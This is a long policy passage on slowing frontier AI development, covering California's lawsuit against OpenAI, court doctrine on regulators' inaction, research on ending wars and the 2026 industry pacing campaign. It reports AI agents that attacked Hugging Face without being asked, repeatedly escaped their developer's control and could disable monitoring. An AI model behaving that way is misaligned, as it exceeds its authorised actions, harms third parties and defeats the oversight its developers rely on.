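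California's case against OpenAI shows what a lawsuit can do and how little some penalties matter. In July 2026, about 700 of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

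California relies on two broad laws that it did not write for AI. One prohibits unfair and unlawful business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

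The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices.

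The most important remedy is probably the court order that California wants, which would require OpenAI to change how it works. A lawsuit about a past accident can thus be used to stop future conduct, and it requires one attorney general and a judge instead of a majority in Congress. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and safer testing would not necessarily slow its progress.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. The company also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether California's allegations are true.

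### Why regulators face more lawsuits for acting

Suppose Congress created a regulator that could forbid dangerous training runs. A company it stopped could sue straight away. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets people challenge a federal agency's action, and the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* (2020) explains that courts can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful.

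Somebody who wanted the regulator to stop a training run would have a much harder time in court, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had approved only for medical purposes. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

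The Court reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation and knows better than judges how to use its limited resources. It compared the refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. It added that an agency generally doesn't use its coercive power against anyone's liberty or property when it refuses to act, whereas enforcement gives judges a definite action to review.

This is close to the distinction between commission and omission. It gives a cautious official a reason to let a model proceed, since blocking it risks a lawsuit from a rich company and allowing it usually brings no lawsuit.

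The presumption has limits. Courts can review a refusal if Congress has told the agency when to enforce the law. In an earlier case about union elections, the law provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue after finding probable cause of a violation, and the Court allowed a union member to challenge the Secretary's refusal. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the decision in *Heckler*, listed four other situations that it left open:

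- The agency claims that it has no legal power over the conduct.
- It shows a pattern of not enforcing clear statutory language.
- It refuses to enforce a regulation of its own that is still in force.
- Its refusal violates somebody's constitutional rights.

Justice Thurgood Marshall would have gone further, by letting courts review refusals in general while giving agencies considerable leeway over their priorities.

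The wording of an AI law could therefore decide whether anyone can challenge a regulator for failing to act. If the law provides that the regulator *may* block a model that fails a safety test, courts will probably leave its refusal alone. If it uses *shall* instead, they are more likely to step in. Courts can decline to review a refusal even when the subject is important. In a nuclear safety case described by the U.S. Department of Justice, a court of appeals applied *Heckler* and declined to review the nuclear regulator's refusal to take enforcement action, because neither the law nor the regulator's own rules gave the court a sufficient standard for judging the refusal.

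*Heckler* concerned a refusal to enforce existing rules, but courts can review some refusals to write new ones. The Supreme Court did so in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), after the EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases.

People who challenge inaction must also show that it harms them personally, a requirement known as standing. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors objected that the FDA had loosened its rules on an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their case for lack of standing. It said that people usually have more difficulty proving that the government caused their harm when they object to how it regulates, or fails to regulate, someone else. The Court accepted that there might be nobody who could sue, which would leave the issue to politics.

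A company that has to halt a training run can easily show that it has lost money. A citizen who fears that a future model will cause a disaster can point only to a small risk of harm that everyone else shares. After an accident, the victims could prove standing to sue much more easily, but it would be too late for the regulator to prevent the harm.

### Whether courts, journalists and open information are enough

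Defenders of constrained government can accept that its vetoes obstruct a slowdown and still argue that it manages risk better. Journalists and courts can expose dangers that a dictator would hide, and officials who fear exposure may act before a disaster. Weeks's account of war supports part of this argument, because the threat of removal after a failure applies whether a leader kept to the default or departed from it. But that threat does less to encourage a slowdown if voters overlook what leaders do to prevent disasters.

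The Hugging Face case is some evidence that open societies find out about accidents and respond to them. OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July, and Hugging Face published its own findings. A coalition of state attorneys general then demanded information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than four months after OpenAI's announcement.

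Investigators also learned of more than 50 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents, beyond the 27 that the company had publicly disclosed, according to Xinhua. They still lacked most of the details. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

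Legal pressure might make companies less open. California's complaint draws on research in which OpenAI reported that its own agents could disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that publishing such findings helps people sue them. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, because companies would also face a penalty for staying silent.

Broader evidence suggests that courts become more active when legislatures are stuck. Tsebelis argues that judges have more freedom to interpret laws when veto players cannot agree to overrule them. He cites research finding that judges are most active in countries with many veto players. The European Court of Justice became less active after European governments stopped requiring unanimity for many decisions, which made laws easier to pass. Deadlock in Congress could leave American judges more room to apply old laws on nuisance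 and negligence to AI. Judges could also use that freedom to read a regulator's powers narrowly, so an active court may either restrain AI companies or protect them.

The evidence about the press is thinner. Journalists can more easily report an accident that affects another company than a dangerous result inside a laboratory. AI companies can also try to shape the coverage. Barnett cites one documented case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site aimed at discrediting critics.

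This evidence comes from individual cases and research on other policies, not from a comparison of how democracies and personalist regimes handle dangerous AI. It is stronger evidence that constrained governments can discover and punish accidents than that they can prevent the first catastrophic one. Prevention requires officials to know what a model can do before its release. Barnett therefore recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

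California already gets some of this information under SB 53. If Congress overrode that law without an equally strong federal duty to report, the country would lose a source of early warnings as well as a state's power to act. A federal law with regular audits could give officials more information than California gets now, even if it did nothing to slow development.

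## Ending a war and cancelling a programme as closer comparisons

A government that wants to slow AI is in much the same position as one that wants to end a war, because both have to interrupt something already under way. Research on how wars end may therefore be a better guide to slowing AI than research on how they start, although there is less of it.

### Rarer wars that last longer

If ending a war needs the same agreement as starting one, vetoes should make wars both rarer and longer. Suppose that a ruler who needs nobody's consent starts a war in 6 per cent of peaceful years and ends one in 30 per cent of war years (the numbers are invented). In the long run, the share of years the country spends at war is

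0.06 / (0.06 + 0.30) ≈ 17 per cent

Now suppose that several bodies must approve any decision to start or end a war, which makes each decision a fifth as likely. The country starts a war in 1.2 per cent of peaceful years and ends one in 6 per cent of war years. It still spends 17 per cent of its time at war, but each war lasts about 17 years on average instead of about 3.

Vetoes therefore help a country at peace but hurt one that is already fighting. A war has a 73 per cent chance of lasting more than five years with vetoes, compared with 17 per cent without them. A country whose companies are already building frontier models is more like the country at war.

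The calculation assumes that vetoes obstruct peace as much as war. That may be wrong, because a legislator who dislikes war has good reason to approve a peace.

### How extra parties prolong civil wars

The best-known evidence that vetoes prolong wars comes from civil wars. Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, collected monthly data on every party to each civil war begun since World War II and found that wars with more veto players lasted longer. With more parties, there are fewer deals that everyone prefers to fighting, and it is harder to judge who is winning. Each party also has a reason to hold out, since the last to sign can demand the most.

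One additional veto player can cut a war's chance of ending at any given time by two thirds, according to the University of Oxford politics blog. If the monthly chance fell from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, for example, the time needed for an even chance of the war being over would rise from about 23 months to about 69. *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (Cunningham 2011) reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two.

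Outside help seems to work less well in these wars too. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis judged 13 of 27 United Nations peacebuilding efforts successful. The Oxford article splits these cases by number of parties and finds success in 10 of the 16 two-party wars but only 3 of the 11 wars with more parties. With so few cases, some of the gap could be chance, or multiparty wars could be harder to settle for other reasons.

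An agreement between two parties may also fail. Rwanda's government and its main rebel group negotiated early and signed a deal in 1993 that could have ended their war, but genocide followed in 1994.

Cunningham's veto players are warring parties, each of which can keep fighting alone, unlike the House or the Senate. The closest counterparts in AI are the companies and countries that can each keep developing it whatever the others decide. If the comparison holds, a slowdown becomes much harder to negotiate each time another developer reaches the frontier, which is a reason to seek agreement while few developers are there.

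Thyne (2012), in *Information, Commitment, and Intra-War Bargaining*, tested how constraints inside governments affected the ending of civil wars from 1946 to 2004. Thyne examined the executive's constitutional and legislative power, the divisions among political factions and how long the leader had held office. Powerful and stable executives were better placed to end wars, because fewer people had to agree to a settlement and the other side had more reason to believe that the leader would still be there to honour it.

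### Whether democracies are slower to stop

The answer is different for wars between states. In *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, Bennett and Stam (1998) studied wars from 1816 to 1990 and found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to win early on, but after about 18 months became far more likely to quit and accept a draw or a loss. If constraints on leaders simply made wars hard to stop, we would expect autocracies to quit first.

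One explanation is that voters tire of a costly war and leaders must listen. But democracies have fought few long wars, and researchers disagree about why they do badly in them. Nakao (2026), in *Democratic victory and war duration*, considers whether democracies are slow to surrender because their leaders would face audience costs for abandoning a commitment, or whether their armies become less effective as a war drags on. Gibler, in *Quick victories*, reports work with Steve Miller on a broader set of disputes, in which democracies were no more likely than other states to have short conflicts. They only seemed to be because they rarely face threats to their territory.

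Territory also matters in civil wars. In *Why Democracies Fight Longer Ethno-Territorial Wars*, Horowitz studied 51 conflicts in which an ethnic group fought for control of its home region. Democracies fought longer than highly authoritarian regimes, partly because authoritarian governments won sooner, but more because they could offer concessions that democratic leaders could not. Some other studies also find that authoritarian regimes have shorter civil wars, while others find no difference.

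So accountability to voters can push a leader either way. A leader has more reason to stop when voters bear the costs and care little about the aim, as in many distant wars, and more reason to continue when stopping means giving up something voters value, especially if other people do most of the suffering. In an ethno-territorial war, for example, the rebels' own region usually takes most of the damage.

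Americans could see an AI slowdown as either kind of peace, as relief from a reckless project or as a concession to a rival. In most polls they want slower AI, but they divide more evenly when the question mentions falling behind China. A president who presents a slowdown as relief will probably find it easier to carry out than one whose opponents can describe it as a concession.

### Leaders who start wars and leaders who inherit them

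A leader who started a war has a personal reason to continue it, because ending it without a victory means admitting a mistake. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) calls leaders culpable if they were in power when the war began, or took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Domestic audiences punished culpable leaders who lost, but not other leaders who lost. Culpable leaders also achieved better results, presumably because they risked punishment if they settled for less.

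Croco's *Understanding Leader Behavior* covers 85 wars and 396 leaders. In any month, the odds of fighting on rather than settling for a loss or a draw were about twice as high for culpable leaders as for others. Among leaders who took over during a war, those odds were 2.7 to 6.6 times as high for those connected to the leader who started it, depending on the model's other variables. Political independence from the predecessor therefore seems to matter more than being new. Whether the country was a democracy made no statistically significant difference.

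Prorok found a similar pattern in civil wars from 1980 to 2010, which were less likely to end or bring concessions under culpable leaders. Such a leader may prolong a losing war, hoping that a late victory will prevent punishment.

New leaders still find it hard to stop a war. Cochran (2022), in *Will Putin's War in Ukraine Continue Without Him?*, examined 85 leaders involved in long and costly foreign interventions. Most kept fighting until they won or left office, including 86 per cent of those who had started the war and 66 per cent of those who inherited it. France changed its government nine times during its war in Indochina before Pierre Mendès-France accepted defeat in 1954.

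Cochran explains this with four accusations that a leader may face over a failed war. Only one applies solely to the leader who started the war. The last column of the table lists ways opponents could adapt each accusation to AI.

| Accusation | What the leader did in the war | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretender | Started a misguided war | Encouraged a reckless race |
| Bungler | Fought it badly | Let companies race without safeguards |
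| Backstabber | Gave up when victory was still possible | Slowed down just before a great medical advance |
| Sellout | Accepted a bad settlement | Signed a treaty that China could evade |

A new president who slowed AI could blame the race on a predecessor, but could still be accused of backstabbing and selling out. Support from people whom voters trust on the subject would help. Cochran makes this point about generals, whose backing protects a leader who withdraws from a war. In AI, the leaders of the main companies might offer similar protection, and several have endorsed pacing.

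Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) argue that leaders can concede defeat in a war more safely if they first blame and replace their ministers. A president who had promoted rapid AI development could similarly blame and dismiss an adviser, then present the slowdown as a correction.

### When the governing coalition changes

Elizabeth Stanley looks beyond the individual leader to the governing coalition, which *Ending the Korean War* (2009) describes as a state's elite group of foreign policy decision-makers. In *The Equifinality of War Termination*, Stanley and Sawyer (2009) found a very strong link between a change of coalition and the end of a war, using one dataset of wars from 1862 to 1990 and another covering 1945 to 2006.

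Stanley identifies three obstacles to ending a war that a new coalition can remove. Leaders may benefit from the war, they may have poor information about how it is going, or they may want to stop but allies or domestic opponents won't let them. Stanley calls this last obstacle entrapment, and it resembles the position of AI executives who say they would pause if every competitor did.

The main example is the Korean War. For its last 15 months, the fighting was at a stalemate and the two sides disagreed only about prisoners. They then accepted terms much like those on offer more than a year earlier. In Stanley's account, Stalin benefited from the war and kept China in it, so peace became possible only after he died in March 1953. Dwight Eisenhower had replaced Harry Truman as US president two months before.

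Slantchev, reviewing Stanley's book *Paths to Peace*, doubts that changes of coalition cause peace as often as the statistics suggest. Stalin's death had nothing to do with the Korean War, but many governments fall because their war policy has failed. If voters or elites install a new coalition in order to end a war, the cause of the peace is whatever changed their minds. Slantchev also offers a different explanation for the peace in Korea: Eisenhower's threat to escalate made both communist powers reconsider.

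The objection also applies to AI. If an accident or job losses led Americans to elect a president who promised to slow AI, and the president then did so, the accident or job losses would be the cause and the change of president would be a step in the process. A change of leader for unrelated reasons could still matter, but nobody could plan on it.

### Libya gives up its weapons programmes

Dictators can cancel a programme quickly. In March 2003 Libyan officials secretly approached Britain about giving up their country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969, made the decision with a small circle that included his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. Libya announced the decision on 19 December, about nine months after the first approach. By the end of January 2004, an American aircraft had flown about 25 tonnes of nuclear and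 missile equipment and documents to Tennessee.

No legislature had to ratify the decision, and officials who wanted to keep the programmes could not block it. Gaddafi was also fully culpable, since he had started the programmes himself. His case fits the finding of *War outcomes and leader tenure* that losing a war does not shorten the time in office of dictators who are hard to remove, whether or not they are culpable. A leader who is safe from punishment for failure has less reason to avoid admitting one.

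People still dispute why Gaddafi stopped when he did. The United States invaded Iraq in the same month that Libya approached Britain, and in October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. But Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons as early as 1999, when it wanted relief from sanctions. The nuclear programme had also been an expensive failure.

Libya's surrender of its nuclear programme lasted, mainly because the equipment had left the country. Gaddafi was less reliable where he kept some control. In late 2009 Libya held up a shipment of its last highly enriched uranium for about a month, complaining that it had received too little in return. After rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi in 2011, the new government found chemical weapons that he had never declared. North Korea has pointed to his fate, which followed a NATO bombing campaign, as a reason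 to keep its nuclear weapons.

### China's measures against its technology companies

China's government acted even faster, and against profitable private companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Ten days later they halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which was expected to raise about $34 billion. Press reports said Xi Jinping made the decision himself. Regulators then acted against other companies.

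| Target | What regulators did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Halted its share sale in November 2020, two days before trading was to begin | Regulators fined it in July 2023 and signalled that the campaign was over |
| Alibaba | Fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021, less than four months after opening an investigation | Xi met Ma and other business leaders in February 2025 |
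| Didi, a ride-hailing company | Ordered app stores to remove its app in July 2021, four days after it listed its shares in New York | Didi could register new users again from January 2023 |
| Private tutoring | Required companies teaching school subjects to become non-profit in July 2021 | The rule stayed, but officials later enforced it less strictly |
| Video games | Stopped approving new games in the summer of 2021 | Approvals resumed in April 2022 |

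The regulators needed no new vote in the legislature, and Alibaba did not contest its fine. Foreign investors lost heavily but had no say. The tutoring company New Oriental dismissed 60,000 workers. An American regulator that tried any of this would have been sued within days.

Much of the campaign did not last. By the spring of 2022 China's economy was weakening, and the Communist Party's leaders promised to support internet companies. The government had shown that it could stop a powerful industry and reverse that decision just as easily.

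The government worried about financial risk, monopolies, private control of data and the political influence of rich founders. It was not trying to slow technology in general, and it kept promoting AI and chip-making throughout the campaign. China's response to the 2026 pacing proposals is better evidence of what it wants for AI than its treatment of Alibaba.

### Why the power to stop is not a wish to stop

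A slowdown requires a leader who wants one and has the power to carry it out. Its probability is roughly the chance that a leader wants a slowdown multiplied by the chance that the leader could then get it. Gaddafi could have ended his nuclear programme in any year after 1970, but for three decades he did not want to. Anyone who looked only at his power to end it would have expected him to do so much sooner.

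The two may even work against each other. Leaders who remove every check on their power may be unusually fond of risk, and they hear less criticism. An adviser who thinks an AI programme is dangerous has little reason to say so to a ruler who is proud of it.

A limit on AI that depends on one person's decision is also easy to undo. If a ruler had a 20 per cent chance of lifting it each year, it would last five years on average. If several bodies had to agree to lift it, and this made repeal a fifth as likely, it would last an average of 25 years. Other countries would know that a limit one ruler can lift is less likely to last, so they would have less reason to slow down in return. A secure dictator can reassure them, as Thyne's results on stable leadership suggest, but only while in power.

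Libya's case suggests a partial remedy in making the first decision physically hard to reverse. A government could dismantle chips or hand them to foreign inspectors, much as Libya gave up its centrifuges, but it could not do the same with algorithms or hidden copies of a model.

### Daily losses and daily benefits

War and AI development differ most in what people experience while they continue. A war kills people every day, and families and newspapers can count the dead. AI development brings new products, and its most serious danger is a future event that may never happen.

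It is unwise to expect democracies to abandon an AI race after a year or two, as they have often abandoned wars, because people come to depend on AI as they use it, while mounting casualties make them tire of a war. Voters who have turned against data centres are a partial exception, but they object more to the buildings than to the models.

Leaders also learn less from AI development than from combat. In the theory Slantchev describes, fighting corrects inflated hopes of victory until both sides can agree on terms. A dangerous model may look like a success until it fails, and each profitable release makes its developers more confident. Safety tests and smaller accidents can partly correct that overconfidence if companies disclose them.

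Cunningham's finding applies better to AI, because it depends on how many parties can continue alone, not on how much they suffer. It may understate the difficulty for AI, because an armed group that holds out for a better deal loses fighters every month, while an AI company that holds out can keep selling its models.

New leaders probably have an advantage in slowing AI, though a smaller one than in ending a war. No president began AI development as a president begins a war, so audiences have less reason to hold any one politician responsible for it. A government that has championed a race is more clearly culpable, and a successor from the same party would share the blame. By the same reasoning, a company's founder may find it harder to slow down than an outsider who takes over.

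Libya and China are evidence that a leader with few constraints can stop a programme or an industry within months, but they are poor evidence that such a leader would stop AI. Gaddafi gave up a programme that had brought him sanctions without producing a bomb, and Xi eased the pressure on technology companies when the economy needed them. Slowing AI would mean holding back something that works because of a danger that nobody has yet seen.

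## What happened when AI companies tried to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the largest American AI companies asked the government to make a slowdown possible. Their chief executives called for a slowdown in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model at the end of November. The campaign offers evidence about who supports, blocks and punishes restraint when companies propose it.

### A letter and an essay

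On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

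The signatories wanted to make it possible to slow down later, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. Barnett similarly recommends keeping restraint possible before imposing it. Nobody needed a similar letter in favour of continuing, because companies could already do that without new tools or a treaty.

By early September Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) this was a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A few days later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI could get out of control and end the world.

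In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's swarm of agents carried out without being asked. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

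Amodei also addressed an old objection to slowing down, that companies would not know what to do with the extra time. He thought this was a good objection in 2023, when models were so weak that studying alignment in them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believed that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

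His plan had three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which would let others verify a slowdown but slows nothing by itself. The second step requires rivals to agree and the third requires governments to agree, so other people can most easily block the steps that would slow AI most.

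### Nine hours of agreement

The other companies' leaders responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was right but the details needed work.

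This went further than what Hassabis and Amodei had said in January, when they offered to support a pause if every competitor joined. Four rivals had now publicly said they were willing to slow down. But the endorsements Berkowitz quotes contain no limit or date, and Berkowitz doubted that the four agreed on what "slow" meant. A company deciding whether to slow down needs to know what its rivals are doing, and it can't learn that from a social media post.

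Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This commitment was more costly than his post, and anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it, although a company may have several reasons to postpone a share sale.

### Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected the idea the next day, while travelling in Ireland. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". His main argument was that "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

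The companies wanted the government's help to slow down, and Trump declined to give it. AI development continued by default, so he did not have to veto a bill or issue an order. His refusal is weak evidence that veto players obstruct slowdowns, because he didn't want a slowdown.

Berkowitz reports that, with the midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep it in session and do something about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. But Congress as a whole was divided and inactive. Garekar (2026) thought significant AI safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

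### Why rivals needed permission

Under antitrust law, AI companies that agreed to develop better models more slowly might look like a cartel, even if they were trying to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A waiver could have provided that support by assuring the companies that the government would not treat a safety agreement as illegal.

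David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline AI companies. Romoser and colleagues still describe Sacks as a White House adviser, so his answer mattered even though it was not a formal ruling.

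Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law. But the option he offered companies is the least effective kind of restraint in Gan's model, where it reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

Sacks also tried to impose an audience cost by inviting the public to notice if the companies carried on as before. Their executives had said that slowing down was necessary. If the companies did not do so voluntarily, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to shape rules for its own benefit.

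A month earlier, Sacks had objected to a regulator on different grounds. Fortune (2026) reports that he compared Amodei's proposal to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and said that China would not accept the same constraints. His comparison implies that immediate release is normal and that the regulator is to blame for any wait. But people accept that they have to wait for a licence before they can drive.

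### How far the United States could slow down alone

China showed little sign of joining the effort to slow down. Berkowitz found nobody there who had similarly changed their mind, and Garekar reports that China was pursuing its own approach to governing AI. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it does not commit either to slower development.

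Amodei accepted that China limits how much American companies can slow down. If they slowed down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese developers would overtake them and endanger national security. On this view, the United States can use the time its lead gives it for safety work, and restricting chip exports to China makes the lead last longer.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees about how much time that would provide. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without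 losing.

Sacks and Lifland both think that slowing down alone is not enough, but Sacks assumes China would refuse to join, while Lifland wants to find out by making an offer. The evidence from 2026 cannot settle whether China would refuse, because the United States never offered it a joint slowdown.

### An accord that set no speed

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Two columnists with opposite politics concluded that it would not slow anyone down. Aronoff (2026) condemned the accord in *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*, while Ossowski (2026) celebrated it as a victory for competition in *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race*.

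Amodei was more positive and noted that the accord supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

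The accord provides some of the checking in Amodei's plan, but it does not slow AI development. It could still help a later slowdown, because rivals will find it easier to trust one another's promises if auditors can establish what each company is doing.

### What Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic made its main announcement on 30 November in a second essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law and listed steps the company had taken voluntarily. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. It had also adopted a waiting period before a new model could help improve later ones. The table draws on *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

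| Step | What changed | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining | It starts in January instead of November, or later if safety work is behind | Evaluators inside the company could confirm it, but the public cannot see a training run |
| Waiting period | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on improving future models | Evaluators would need records of how staff used the model |
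| Paused releases | No general release of new frontier models until the systems that detect misuse improve | Anyone can see whether a model comes out, but not why |
| Moved staff | Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following | Evaluators could check who works on what |

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the delay does much less for safety, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only one training run, and its staff can continue their research and improve their methods in the meantime.

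The waiting period could matter more. If Anthropic kept it in place as AI took over more and more research, Lifland's model projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The 14-day wait is well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors, while Amodei presented the shorter wait as an experiment that might be extended.

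A delay also has less effect when progress is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks and then resumed at twice its earlier speed, it would have been back on its old schedule six weeks later.

Still, Anthropic did slow some things down, and it needed nobody's permission. The American government has more power over AI than any single company, but it did not change the speed of development in the same months. The restraints that depended on rivals, the president or China did not go ahead.

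### What outsiders can confirm

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so outsiders can check what it announced. Until METR reports on the delay and the waiting period, the public has only the company's account of both. Amodei also promised that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

People judging the delay on 30 November could not have known what Anthropic's unreleased models were able to do. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumours that the company had found ways to defeat encryption using AI, which some experts dismissed as overblown. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, confirmed that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased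 models. Amodei's promise may still be accurate, since a discovery is not an incident.

It is harder to say how much the other companies have slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development, and like the other signatories of the accord it must now hire an outside auditor. But an auditor who checks safety controls will not necessarily check how fast the company is moving. On 29 November, by contrast, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. The next day, Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's first essay less than three months earlier.

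### Investors did not punish the delay

Anthropic had far more to lose from disappointing investors in November than in September. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. The shares sold at $83 but fell as low as $73.85 the following week.

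After the announcement, the shares opened about 7 per cent higher and closed 15.9 per cent up at $106.45, their highest close since the listing. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value. If investors believed that slower development would reduce the company's future profits, the price should have fallen.

Other things could explain much of the rise. The closing price implies that the shares had ended the previous trading day at about $92, already roughly 24 per cent above their low, before the essay appeared. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) relays a report that the rise was the second double-digit gain in a row. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, suggests that the safety measures increased trust in the company, but also mentions bargain-hunting and a general rise in technology shares. The news about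 encryption may have persuaded some buyers that Anthropic's unreleased models were unusually powerful.

Alphabet's shares rose 7.4 per cent on the same day, after its AI division, Google DeepMind, had credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. Investors were buying shares both in a company that was slowing down and in one that was advertising its acceleration. Anthropic's share price shows at most that a profitable company can announce a six-week delay without frightening its shareholders, who might react differently to a delay of two years.

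### Who had to justify themselves

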